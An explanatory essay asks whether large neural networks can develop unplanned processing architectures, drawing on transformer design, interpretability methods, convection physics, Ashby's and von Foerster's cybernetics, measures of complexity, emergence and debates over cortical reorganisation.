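# Whether large neural networks can organise themselves into processing architectures nobody planned

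## What designers fix in a neural network and what training decides

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Most of its settings come from training on examples, not from a programmer. These networks run today's chatbots, image generators and coding agents.

Some physical systems form large-scale order without a plan, through the interactions of their parts, which physicists call self-organisation. The question is whether a very large neural network might similarly develop, as it learns, a new *processing architecture* (a general way of handling information) that nobody planned. The answer depends largely on what the designers specify and what the network learns in training.

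### Units, weights and gradient descent

The basic element of a network is the *unit*, or artificial neuron, a small mathematical function. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. One common curve turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. Units form *layers*, and in the simplest networks each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. Without the curve, a hundred layers could compute only what a single layer can.

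Nearly everything a network has learned is stored in its weights, but individual weights mean little on their own. A specialist shown the weights −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191, an example from Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, would struggle to tell what sort of model they came from.

Training needs a measure of the model's error, called the *loss*. A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes the loss as the sum, over all positions in the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 for the right token adds about 1.39 to the loss, a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69, and a probability of 1 adds nothing.

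*Gradient descent* is the method that lowers this number. For each weight, the training program works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. It then applies one rule:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5 and no bias or activation function. The input is 2 and the right answer is 3, but the network gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the loss is the squared error, it is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is then 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8, so a larger weight would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.9. The output rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. A second step brings the weight to 1.14 and the loss to about 0.52. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would have overshot, raising the weight to 2.9 and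 the loss to 7.84.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) says that small variants of this rule account for almost all training in deep learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows the scale this training can reach. The larger of the report's two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text in batches of at most 94.4 million tokens, which implies at least about 350,000 updates. The engineers used Muon, a more elaborate relative of plain gradient descent, for most of the weights. Every version of the rule adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, and no term in the rule specifies how the network as a whole should divide up its work.

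### The transformer

Most large language models use a design from 2017 called the *transformer*. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

A transformer first converts each token of the input into a vector, a long list of numbers (7,168 of them in DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The vector then passes through the layers, and each layer adds to it. This running vector is called the *residual stream*. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. The stream starts with little more than the token's identity and ends with enough information to predict the next token. Its content after any layer is the starting vector plus all the contributions so far, so researchers can ask what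 each part of the network contributed.

A standard layer has two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and earlier positions, converts the resulting scores into shares that add up to one, mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. If the text contains "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She", a head at "She" might put most of its share on "Curie" and bring information about her to that position. The other kind of component, the *multi-layer perceptron* (MLP), is a block of ordinary units that works on each position separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on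 the internals of networks, MLPs do much of the work of transforming information and retrieving facts.

After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the residual stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Within a single run, information moves only from the first layer to the last. It gets back to the first layer through the text, since each chosen token becomes part of the next input.

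Current models differ in places from the account above. Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K3, gave later layers a way to draw on the outputs of particular earlier layers, and DeepSeek widened the residual path, as Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. These changes affect how layers are connected, but the account still covers the main flow of information.

### Where the builders' plan stops

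*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes a fixed order in which people first define the network's structure and training then finds values for its parameters. Here, *architecture*, or design, means what people decide in that first step: the number of layers, the possible connections between them, and the operation each part performs. People also choose the objective (the loss), the data, and the learning rate and its schedule.

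The designers of many recent models also choose to use a *mixture of experts*. They split a layer's MLP into many smaller ones, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to a few of them. The table compares the choices in *DeepSeek-V4* with those in Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*.

| Design choice | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
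| Attention heads | 128 | 96 |
| Experts to choose from | 384 | 896 |
| Experts chosen for each token | 6 | 16 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | about 128,000 | about 160,000 |
| Total weights | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| Weights in use for each token | 49 billion | 104 billion |

Training sets the weights, and through them the network's *learned organisation*, which is its division of labour and flow of information. An attention head is designed to compare queries with keys, but training decides whether it tracks pronouns, closing brackets or dates. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Training can also leave a possible connection unused by driving its weights towards zero, but it cannot add a connection that the design has no place for.

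Design and training can be closely intertwined, as they are in experts. DeepSeek's engineers decided that there would be 384 experts and that six would work on any token, while training shaped the experts and most of the routing. A preset rule assigns tokens to experts in the first three expert layers, and a small extra term in the loss discourages the router from overloading a few experts. The loss still spiked unexpectedly at times during training. The engineers traced these spikes to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. They found two remedies that worked, but could not fully explain why.

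According to *Deep Learning* (2020), a survey of surveys, the architecture stays the same throughout training while the weights change, but engineers now sometimes schedule a change in how the network operates partway through. They trained the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the first trillion tokens with dense attention, in which a head can draw on every earlier position available to it, and later switched to sparse attention, which selects a limited number of those positions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went through the same switch after a longer dense stage. Anyone who saw only the finished network, or a kink in its learning curve, could mistake such a switch for something the network had developed through training.

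### Three timescales of change

A network could "reorganise" at three very different speeds, and a claim about one of them needs its own evidence.

*Activations*, the numbers that units and layers produce as they process an input, change fastest, because they are computed anew for every token. Depending on the question, the attention heads draw on different words and the router picks different experts. A few worked examples in the prompt can even get a model to carry out a task it would otherwise fail. The weights stay the same throughout, so the conversation leaves no lasting change in the network.

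Training changes a network's weights, while its design stays fixed or changes only on schedule. Krishnamurthy puts the training run of GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, at 100 days on 25,000 processors. During training, a network goes from random weights to producing fluent language, so a great deal of organisation must form within that design.

Designers can change the architecture from one model to the next. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026 and those of its successor, K3.1 Pro, a hundred days later. According to Raschka's comparison, the company kept the same type of attention in 69 of the 93 layers and replaced the attention operation in the other 24. Those 24 layers attend to all the preceding text in K3, whereas in K3.1 Pro a learned component first selects up to 2,048 positions for them. Moonshot chose to add this component, and training determines which positions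 it selects.

Most deployed models can change only in the fastest of these ways, because their developers freeze the weights when training ends. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes most of today's AI systems as static after deployment. A chatbot that seems to learn a user's preferences is normally using text that the software adds to its input.

Researchers are working on exceptions. In *In-Place Test-Time Training*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) update some of a language model's weights during use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes a method that trains a model during use on rewards derived from its own sampled answers. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) counts 87 papers in this area and predicts that the division between training and use will become "a continuum of update timescales". Google Research has proposed a "sleep" phase in which a model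 stops taking input and moves recent information into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* notes that this method still works within a fixed architecture and under training rules that people define.

A network's weights can also change without gradient descent. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its graded answers and a limited number of test runs, and blocked every form of training. The model diagnosed a fault in its answers and wrote new values into its weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 unseen mathematics problems. Of the smaller related models, one made no edit and two made edits that broke them. The experiment blurs the distinction between training and use,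 but the model's design stayed fixed because the model could only replace blocks of numbers with blocks of the same shape.

### How researchers look inside

Since nobody writes the weights by hand, nobody knows in advance which part of a trained network does what. Researchers have two basic ways to find out. The first is to run the network on chosen inputs, record the numbers inside it, called activations, and test what information they carry. A common tool is the *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations alone. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. The second method, *ablation*, tests for use. Researchers remove part of the activity, or replace it with zeros, its average value or values from a different input, and measure how much worse the network does. Suppose a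 model answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly, but only 27 after researchers replace the output of one attention head with its average. The score has fallen by 70 per cent, so the head mattered for those questions. Careful researchers also ablate randomly chosen parts of the same size and check whether unrelated abilities suffer.

In a well-known result, researchers studied a small transformer with two layers of attention and no MLPs, and found that two of its heads work together to continue repeated sequences. After A B C A B, for example, they predict C. A head in the first layer marks each position with the token just before it, so the position of C also contains information about B. A head in the second layer, working at the final B, uses that information to find C. Ablation experiments confirmed that heads of this second kind matter for the model's use of context. The designers supplied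 the heads, but they came to work together through training.

Ablation can mislead in larger networks because several pathways often do the same job. When one is removed, others may compensate, so a small drop in performance does not show that the removed part was unused. Researchers therefore also run the reverse test, keeping only the suspected parts and replacing the activity everywhere else. Few explanations fully pass both tests. Barez and colleagues estimate that the parts researchers identify for a behaviour together typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in it.

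## Self-organisation and whether a machine can reorganise itself

The two attention heads that continue repeated sequences work together, though no engineer designed them to. Physics has much simpler cases of parts that arrange themselves without instructions. One of the best understood is Rayleigh–Bénard convection, which can occur in a thin layer of liquid on a warm plate.

### A fluid layer heated from below

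When a layer of water 5 millimetres deep lies between two horizontal plates and the lower plate is kept slightly warmer than the upper one, heat flows up through the water continuously. A system with a continuous flow like this is out of equilibrium. Physicists call it *far from equilibrium* when the flow through it is strong enough that small disturbances may not die away.

While the temperature difference is small, the water stays still and heat spreads by conduction. Yet the layer is top-heavy, because warm water is lighter than cold. If a random jostle lifts a small parcel of warm water, the parcel arrives among colder, heavier water, and buoyancy pushes it higher. Friction slows it down, and it loses its extra warmth to the water around it. At first these two brakes are stronger than the push, and the disturbance fades. A single quantity, the Rayleigh number, expresses the balance:

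Ra = gαΔTd³ / (νκ)

Here g is the strength of gravity, α the fraction by which the water expands per degree, ΔT the temperature difference, d the depth, ν the viscosity and κ the rate at which heat spreads. The still layer becomes unstable when Ra passes about 1,708. At room temperature, water 5 millimetres deep reaches this point with a temperature difference of roughly 1 °C, and a layer twice as deep needs an eighth of that difference.

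Above the threshold, a chance disturbance grows because rising water draws colder water down beside it, and the sinking water pushes more warm water up. Faster circulation limits this growth by carrying more heat upwards, which weakens the temperature contrast that drives it. Physicists call such feedback *nonlinear* because the effect is not proportional to the cause. The water ends up in long parallel rolls, each about as wide as the layer is deep, with neighbouring rolls turning in opposite directions. This pattern extends across the whole vessel even though each molecule interacts only with those close to it.

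The experimenter chose the plates, the depth and the heat, but did not specify the rolls, and neither did any part of the system. Strictly speaking, order counts as *self-organisation* only if no part of the system and no outside agent specifies it.

Ilya Prigogine, who won the 1977 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, used the term *dissipative structure* for a pattern that lasts only while energy flows through the system. Convection rolls stop when the heat is turned off, whereas a salt crystal keeps its order in a sealed jar. Researchers disagree about whether self-organisation always needs such a flow.

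The German physicist Hermann Haken, who started from the theory of the laser, described self-organisation with two more terms. A *control parameter* is an outside condition, such as the temperature difference or the power supplied to a laser, whose slow change brings on new order at a threshold. A laser's atoms, for example, emit light independently below the threshold and in step above it. An *order parameter* is a number that measures the new order, such as the speed of the rolls. Haken generalised this concept from the existing theory of phase transitions (changes of state such as melting). His main point was that near a threshold most of a system's variables adjust quickly to a few slow ones, so one or two order parameters can describe the behaviour of billions of parts. Whether physics has a general law that predicts such order in any driven system is a separate question.

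### The simplest threshold model

One short equation captures the onset of the rolls:

dx/dt = rx − x³

The order parameter x is the speed of the rolls, positive for one direction of turning and negative for the other. The control parameter r is how far the heating is above its threshold, so r is negative when the heating is below the threshold. The left side of the equation is the rate at which x changes. On the right, rx is the feedback that makes a disturbance grow or fade, and −x³ is the self-limiting effect, which matters little until x is large. The table gives the rate of change for two values of r.

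| Current value of x | Rate of change when r = −1 | Rate of change when r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | +0.101 | −0.024 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.101 | +0.024 |
| 0.5 | −0.625 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.816 | −0.066 |

With r = −1, the system returns to x = 0 from any starting value. With r = 0.25, a value of 0.1 grows and a value of 0.6 falls, and both end at 0.5. Negative starting values end at −0.5 in the same way. The rate of change at 0 is still zero, but any disturbance, however small, moves the system away from it. A start of 0.001 takes about 23 units of time to reach 0.25 and then settles at 0.5, while a start of −0.001 settles at −0.5.

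The equation determines the threshold at r = 0, the speed of growth and the final size, which is the square root of r. The final size therefore rises from zero without a jump as the heating increases, although the curve bends sharply at the threshold. Chance determines only the sign, which in the fluid is the direction a given roll turns. A small constant push can determine the sign instead. With 0.01 added to the right side of the equation, a start of −0.001 now ends on the positive side, though a start of −0.1 still ends on the negative one.

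So order can be unplanned and still predictable. Nobody chose +0.5, but anyone who knows the equation can list both outcomes in advance. Real convection has more possible outcomes, including rolls and hexagons, and the physics of the fluid still determines what they are.

### Order needs surroundings

The word "self" was disputed early on. In May 1959 the physicist Heinz von Foerster opened a conference talk on self-organising systems by claiming that none exist. His argument, reprinted in *Understanding Understanding* (von Foerster, 2003), rests on the second law of thermodynamics, under which the *entropy* of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, never falls.

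Von Foerster imagined a universe inside an insulating shell and divided it into a system and its environment. If the system organises itself, its entropy falls, and the entropy of the environment must rise by at least as much, and usually more. If the shell enclosed only the system, nothing outside could absorb the disorder, so the system's entropy could not fall. An isolated system therefore cannot organise itself, and von Foerster used the term "self-organising" only for systems in constant contact with an environment that can supply energy and order. The water layer meets his condition because the two plates supply and remove its heat.

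Von Foerster also asked what a system takes from its environment, and illustrated his answer with a box of small cubes with magnetised faces. In one version, the three faces that meet at one corner of each cube have north poles outwards and the three at the opposite corner have south poles. Shaking a heap of these cubes, he said, produces an elaborate ordered structure. He called this "order from noise". The shaking supplies energy but no plan. As in the threshold equation, chance produces variation and the properties of the parts determine what can form. Here, von Foerster had chosen those properties himself when he glued on the magnets.

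Von Foerster measured the gain in order with a formula from information theory, R = 1 − H/Hₘ, where H is the system's actual uncertainty and Hₘ is the greatest uncertainty it could have. If a cube is equally likely to be in any of four positions, H and Hₘ are both 2 bits and R is 0. If shaking rules out two of the positions, H falls to 1 bit and R rises to 0.5.

R can also rise because Hₘ grows, for example when someone adds parts and fits them into the existing order. Von Foerster accepted this as self-organisation, but W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), did not. In a 1961 handout quoted by Principia Cybernetica Web, he argued that Hₘ changes only when someone redefines the system, so only a fall in H counts. Ashby's restriction suits neural networks better. When a company builds a model with more layers, it increases the number of possible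 arrangements without the network reorganising itself.

### Ashby's two arguments

Ashby thought the nervous system was a *determinate* machine, meaning one whose present state fixes its next state, and that it could also spontaneously reorganise itself. As he wrote in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System* in 1947, many people denied that a machine could do both. A machine that always follows the same rule seems unable to change its own organisation.

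Ashby's solution relies on variables that stay constant for a while and then jump, which he called *step functions*. Electric switches and fuses behave this way. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) gives the example of the human bladder after a spinal injury, which fills while a nerve centre in the spine is inactive. Suppose the centre switches on at 400 millilitres, emptying the bladder, and switches off again at 50. An observer who records only the volume will find that 200 millilitres is sometimes followed by more and sometimes by less, so the bladder seems to change how it works for no reason. If the observer also records whether the nerve centre is active, one unchanging rule accounts for both.

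Ashby generalised the point to machines with some visible variables and some hidden step functions. The visible part can show as many patterns of behaviour as the hidden step functions have combinations of values. He also proved a converse, that an isolated machine with several characteristic patterns of behaviour must contain step functions. People who called living things determinate and people who called them spontaneous could both be right, because they were talking about different sets of variables.

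Slow, smooth changes can produce such jumps. In one of Ashby's examples, a ball rests at one spot on a surface while that spot slowly rises and another sinks. The ball stays put for a long time, but once its spot is the higher of the two, it rolls quickly to the other and remains there. Whether this counts as a jump also depends on the observer's timescale, since a change that looks gradual over four seconds looks instantaneous on a graph covering eighty seconds.

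The router in a mixture-of-experts network is a component of this kind, since a tiny difference in the residual stream can change which experts it chooses. The layer, including its router, applies one fixed rule, but it would seem to switch between different operations to anyone who ignored the router.

By 1962 Ashby had reached a stricter conclusion, that a machine cannot change its own organisation, in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (Ashby, 1962). The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains the reasoning in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Ashby defined a system's organisation as the rule that takes its present state to its next state, so a self-organising system would have to change that rule. Suppose a machine follows rule f in some states and rule g in the others. Then a single unchanging rule, "apply f here and g there", covers all its states. If a signal from outside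 switches the machine from f to g, the rule does change, but the machine has not changed it. If the source of the signal counts as part of the machine, the combined rule is fixed again.

*More on self-organisation varieties*, a commentary on Ashby's work, quotes his view that a machine can at most appear self-organising, and only when it is coupled to another machine. The first machine is then self-organising as a part of the larger whole. Ashby's homeostat worked this way. It had four interconnected electrical units, and when their readings went out of bounds, a higher level of the machine reset the connections at random until the units became stable. Von Foerster had reached a similar conclusion from thermodynamics, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System* credits both men with extending the term from the organism alone to the organism together with its environment.

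Ashby's argument applies almost unchanged to a neural network. With its weights frozen, the network is his machine S, which turns inputs into outputs by one fixed rule. The second machine is the training program together with the data, and it gives the network a new rule at every update. The complete state of the combined system comprises the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generator. The same procedure, which includes any switch the engineers scheduled, turns each complete state into the next throughout training. In Ashby's sense, then, the network does not reorganise itself, and the organisation of the combined system does not change.

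This argument is correct, but it applies equally to every determinate machine and, if Ashby was right about the nervous system, to every brain. It therefore cannot distinguish a network that develops a new way of processing information from one that does not. The useful part of the argument is the requirement to specify where the system ends. It also matters how the two machines interact. The homeostat's upper level reset connections blindly, whereas gradient descent computes each change from the network's current weights. Each weight's next change depends on the current values of the others, so the network helps determine how training changes it.

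### Measuring organisation

In *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, Shalizi replies to Ashby that most people mean something else by self-organisation. In the water layer, for example, the laws of fluid motion are the same before and after the rolls appear, so by Ashby's definition the layer has not reorganised itself, even though the pattern of flow those laws produce has changed. In the notebook page *Self-Organization* (1997), Shalizi more plainly calls something self-organising if it tends to become more organised when left to itself.

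The word "organised" still needs a definition. In *Quantifying Self-Organization in Cyclic Cellular Automata*, Shalizi and Shalizi give several reasons against the obvious one, a fall in entropy. Some magnetic systems at low temperature have very low entropy but no significant organisation. Living bodies are the standard example of organised things, yet they are thoroughly mixed at the molecular level. Some biological structures form because doing so raises entropy.

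Shalizi, Shalizi and Haslinger, in *Quantifying Self-Organization with Optimal Predictors*, propose to measure *statistical complexity* instead. This is the least amount of information about a system's past that someone needs in order to predict its future as well as possible. To find it, sort all possible pasts into groups, so that two pasts belong to the same group exactly when they give the same probabilities for what comes next. Each group is a *causal state*. The complexity C is the information, in bits, needed to say which causal state the system is in:

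C = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each causal state and the sum runs over all of them. With a fair coin, every past gives the same odds for the next toss. There is one causal state and C is 0. A sequence of nothing but heads also has one causal state and also scores 0. A sequence that alternates between heads and tails has two, because the prediction depends on the last toss, and if each is equally likely, C is 1 bit. Complete disorder and complete uniformity therefore both count as unorganised, and this is where the measure parts company with von Foerster's, which gives an unbroken run of heads the top score of 1.

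For a system spread out in space, the researchers calculate C at each point, using only the earlier events that could have influenced that point and the later events that it could influence. They call a system self-organised between two times if C has risen and the rise is not entirely due to outside agents.

Shalizi and colleagues tested the measure on a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all follow one simple local rule. Their grid had 300 × 300 cells, each with one of four colours in a fixed cycle. A cell moves to the next colour if at least T of its eight neighbours have that colour. From a random start, T = 1 produces small local oscillations, T = 2 large rotating spirals, T = 3 a constantly changing mixture of travelling waves, and T = 4 static blocks of colour. By eye, the spirals are the most organised and the waves come second. The researchers ran 30 simulations for each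 value of T. C rose from near zero to a plateau in all four cases and ended highest for the spirals, followed by the waves, the blocks and the oscillations. The rule never changed during a run, so these grids organise themselves in the ordinary sense and are still consistent with Ashby's argument.

The agreement with intuition is good evidence for the measure on systems of this kind, which have no outside input. Neural networks are a much harder case because a language model learns from trillions of tokens of text that people have organised, and Shalizi and colleagues state that no method exists for working out how much of a rise in C comes from structured input. In *Self-Organization*, Shalizi gives learning as an example of this difficulty and admits to having only a vague idea of how to proceed.

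The 2004 paper suggests two approaches. One treats the input as a cause and estimates its effect with the methods of causal inference. The other replaces the input with statistically similar noise and compares the results. For a language model, the second approach might mean training one copy on ordinary text and another on the same words in scrambled order. If only the copy trained on ordinary text developed a certain division of labour, the structure of the text was necessary for it, but this would not show that the text had specified it. Convection rolls, for example, need heat, but the heat contains no description of a roll. When an outcome requires both the input and the interactions among the parts, there may be no meaningful way to say what percentage each contributed.

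Gershenson and Heylighen show in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* that the same system can appear to organise or disorganise itself depending on how coarsely an observer describes it. For example, the information exchanged between a network's layers could become more orderly while its individual weights look as patternless as before. Anyone who claims that a network has organised itself therefore needs to say at which level, preferably before measuring.

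### Optimisation, selection and self-modification

Gradient descent lowers a loss that people have chosen, which might seem to rule out self-organisation from the start. The threshold equation shows that it does not. Its right side, rx − x³, is exactly the downhill slope of the quantity

V = x⁴/4 − rx²/2

With r = 0.25, V is 0 at x = 0 and about −0.016 at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. The model of the convection rolls is therefore also a case of gradient descent, with infinitely small steps and V as the loss. *Optimisation* means that some quantity goes down (or up), however the parts come to be arranged. Fitting a straight line to points on a graph is optimisation, but no large-scale order forms. The rotating spirals in the cellular automaton are ordered, but they keep returning to earlier configurations, which would be impossible if some quantity fell at every step. The people who train a network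 specify the loss, but the loss doesn't specify how the parts of the network should divide the work. Whether training resembles convection in other ways, such as being far from equilibrium, is a separate question.

*Evolution by selection* requires a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of copies. Convection rolls leave no copies, and gradient descent calculates adjustments to a single network, with no competing variants. Ashby used the word "selection" more widely. In a passage quoted by Principia Cybernetica Web, he argued that every machine selects as it goes to equilibrium, since it ends in some states and abandons others. *Design for a Brain* likewise compares learning to natural selection, with stable patterns of behaviour replacing unstable ones. Shalizi objects that some of this is overstated, because certain chaotic systems wander through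 nearly all their possible states and never reach equilibrium. Even where Ashby's description fits, the states that persist are not inherited, so small improvements cannot build up over generations as they do in living things.

In *deliberate self-modification*, a system works out a change to itself and then makes it, as a language model did when Fan and colleagues allowed it to edit its own weights. An engineer could have made the same edit by hand. The edit does not meet the definition of self-organisation, however surprising it was to observers, because one process specified the new values. All training was blocked, so the other weights could not adjust to the new ones, and the edit could not set off a wider rearrangement like the one that spreads through a heated fluid.

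## What would count as a new processing architecture

Few people would say that a language model has a new architecture just because it has rewritten a block of its own weights. Training changes nearly every weight in a network, and many of those changes only make the network slightly better at something it already does. A claim that a network has reorganised itself therefore needs a standard for what must change and by how much.

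### Four grades of change

A *circuit*, the smallest unit of organisation worth naming, is a set of connected units in a trained network that together carry out an identifiable computation. A network may show any of four grades of change between two points in its training, or between its states before and after further training.

| Grade | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Change of use | Existing circuits do more or less of the work | After further training on legal text, a model relies more on a circuit for copying quotations |
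| 2. New circuit | Some units carry out a computation for one task that no part of the network performed before | A group of units learns to carry digits in addition |
| 3. New general organisation | Many different tasks come to share a new division of labour or a new route for information, within the same design | Most layers start to exchange intermediate results through one small common store |
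| 4. New design | The layers, the possible connections or the operations change | Moonshot replaces the attention operation in 24 layers of its model |

A change of use or a new circuit is ordinary learning. A new processing architecture requires at least a new general organisation. Gradient descent cannot produce a new design in a standard model.

A new general organisation differs from a new circuit in how many tasks depend on it, and there is no natural cut-off between the two. The two attention heads that continue repeated sequences form a new circuit, since neither can do the job alone. Whether they amount to more depends on how many other tasks fail without them. Breadth alone is not enough, because a model that stores twice as many facts does better on many tasks but may look up those facts exactly as before.

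### Hard cases

Suppose training drives half of a network's weights to zero. This is not a new design, because later training could restore many of those connections. How to classify the change depends on the connections that remain. The network works much as before if the lost half did very little, but it has a new general organisation if the remaining half forms two separate streams, one for grammar and one for facts, and tasks of all kinds use both.

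If an engineer then deletes the zeroed connections to save computing time, the design changes, but the smaller network gives the same output for every input. So a higher grade does not always mean a larger change in what the network does.

Some units stop learning and are hard to recover, even though the design still includes them. If a unit's activation function turns negative sums into zero, and its sum is negative for every training example, then its output and the gradients for its weights are always zero. Gradient descent then can't change those weights unless changes in earlier layers make the sum positive for at least one example.

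A network might also simulate another kind of network. A *recurrent* network, for example, feeds its result back into itself at each step. A transformer has no such loop within a single run, but it could imitate one by using successive layers for successive steps. Its design would stay the same, as a laptop's chip does when it runs a new program, and would still limit the simulation. If each simulated step takes two layers, a 60-layer network can simulate at most 30 steps per token. The simulation counts as a new circuit if it serves one task and as a new general organisation if it serves many.

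Claims of simulation can be too easy to make, because almost anything simulates almost anything else under a loose enough scheme for translating one system's states into the other's. Researchers should therefore fix the translation in advance and then alter the simulated state inside the transformer. If the claim is right, the transformer's later behaviour will change according to the recurrent network's rules.

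### Unspecified, unpredicted and unwanted

"Unplanned" can mean that nobody specified a result, that nobody predicted it or that nobody wanted it. Convection rolls are unspecified but predictable, and a teacher who demonstrates them wants them to appear. A result can also be specified and wanted but unpredicted, as when an engineer adds a term to the loss that rewards a particular structure, doubts that it will work, and then finds that the structure forms.

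A company that adopts sparse attention to save computing time knows that its model will sometimes skip a relevant passage. The company specified and predicted this drawback but didn't want it. Nobody specified, predicted or wanted the spikes in the loss during DeepSeek's training run, so they were unplanned in every sense. Developers can also want something they can't specify or predict. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2025) describes language-model research as a field where people look for emergent behaviours for "previously unimagined use cases".

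Whether a result is predicted depends on who is predicting and when. Once researchers have found a circuit in one model, they can expect it in the next, even though nobody specifies it. Self-organisation requires only that nobody specified the result, so neither surprise nor harm is evidence of it.

### A simpler description of the inside

Surprise has nevertheless become a common test. Many researchers call an ability of a language model "emergent" if it appears suddenly in larger models, though others dispute whether such jumps are real or come from how tests are scored. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that neither suddenness nor surprise is enough. For example, a program that fails until someone adds its last missing loop also improves suddenly, but this isn't emergence.

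*Emergence* here has the meaning physicists give it. It requires new variables, fewer than the original ones, that predict the system's behaviour without the details. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and other bulk properties, without tracking individual molecules. The change that makes such a description possible can be gradual.

Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

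- **Scaling:** adding more parts of the same kind produces an organisation that a new, short description fits.
- **Criticality:** a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organisation.
- **Compression:** the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work better.
- **Novel bases:** the system finds a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
- **Generalisation:** abilities that arise from one task help with different ones.

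Learning systems are harder to judge than fluids. Convection is what the paper calls "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts interacting in simple ways produce complex structure. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because it extracts structure from a complex environment and training adjusts each weight individually. If extensive training in effect programs a property into the model, the researchers would hardly call that property emergent. They add that claims of emergence become weaker the more information language contains about the world. Test scores cannot show whether a property is emergent, so researchers have to look inside the network.

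One example Krakauer and colleagues discuss is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its activations. This looks like compression, since the state of 64 squares summarises a long list of moves. But another study described the supposed board model as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses the board to predict moves. They find work by Guth and Ménard on image networks more persuasive, because a qualitative change in the statistics of the weights coincided with a turning point in the network's error.

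A new general organisation must have a short description, because someone who can only list billions of weights cannot say what the organisation is. However, a short description does not show that an organisation is general or new. The Othello board can be described briefly, but it serves only one game, even if the network uses it. If a description fits a network equally well before and after a change, the organisation it describes is not new.

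### Apparent rewiring in brains

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about injured brains. After an amputation, a stroke or the loss of a sense, brain maps often seem to show one region taking over the work of another. Makin and Krakauer (2023) argue in *Against cortical reorganisation* that the brain is using capacities it already had. They count a change as true reorganisation only if a region receives a new input (or, in motor areas, produces a new output), it performs a computation it does not perform in a typical brain, and these changes matter for behaviour.

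In one experiment, researchers numbed a person's index finger, and the neighbouring fingers then appeared to take over its territory in the brain. The mapping method assigned each spot to the finger that activated it most, and the numbed finger was no longer included in the comparison. When the researchers left the same finger out of the scans from before the numbing, they got a statistically identical map, so the territory had already been responding to the neighbouring fingers. Researchers could similarly mistake existing responses for reorganisation in a network if they label each attention head or expert by the task that activates it most.

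The best case for reorganisation comes from ferrets. Researchers redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the hearing pathway, and the auditory cortex developed a map of line orientations like the one in visual cortex. The ferrets could still detect light with the normal visual pathway damaged, but largely lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer reply that detecting a light may need only a general ability to detect signals. The test did not require the ferrets to tell orientations apart, so it did not show that the new map was useful.

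Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept the three criteria as a reasonable standard for reorganisation in the strict sense, but doubt that stronger use of old inputs can explain everything seen in people born blind. Parts of these people's visual cortex respond more to sentences with complex syntax, and activity there also varies with the difficulty of mathematical problems. Stronger activity goes with better performance on syntactic tasks, and it is hard to see which visual computation could be reused for syntax. They keep the term "functional reorganization" for changes in when a region becomes active and which other regions it interacts with, without claiming that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation. Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024), in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*, defend the stronger view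 that the developing cortex can take on very different functions.

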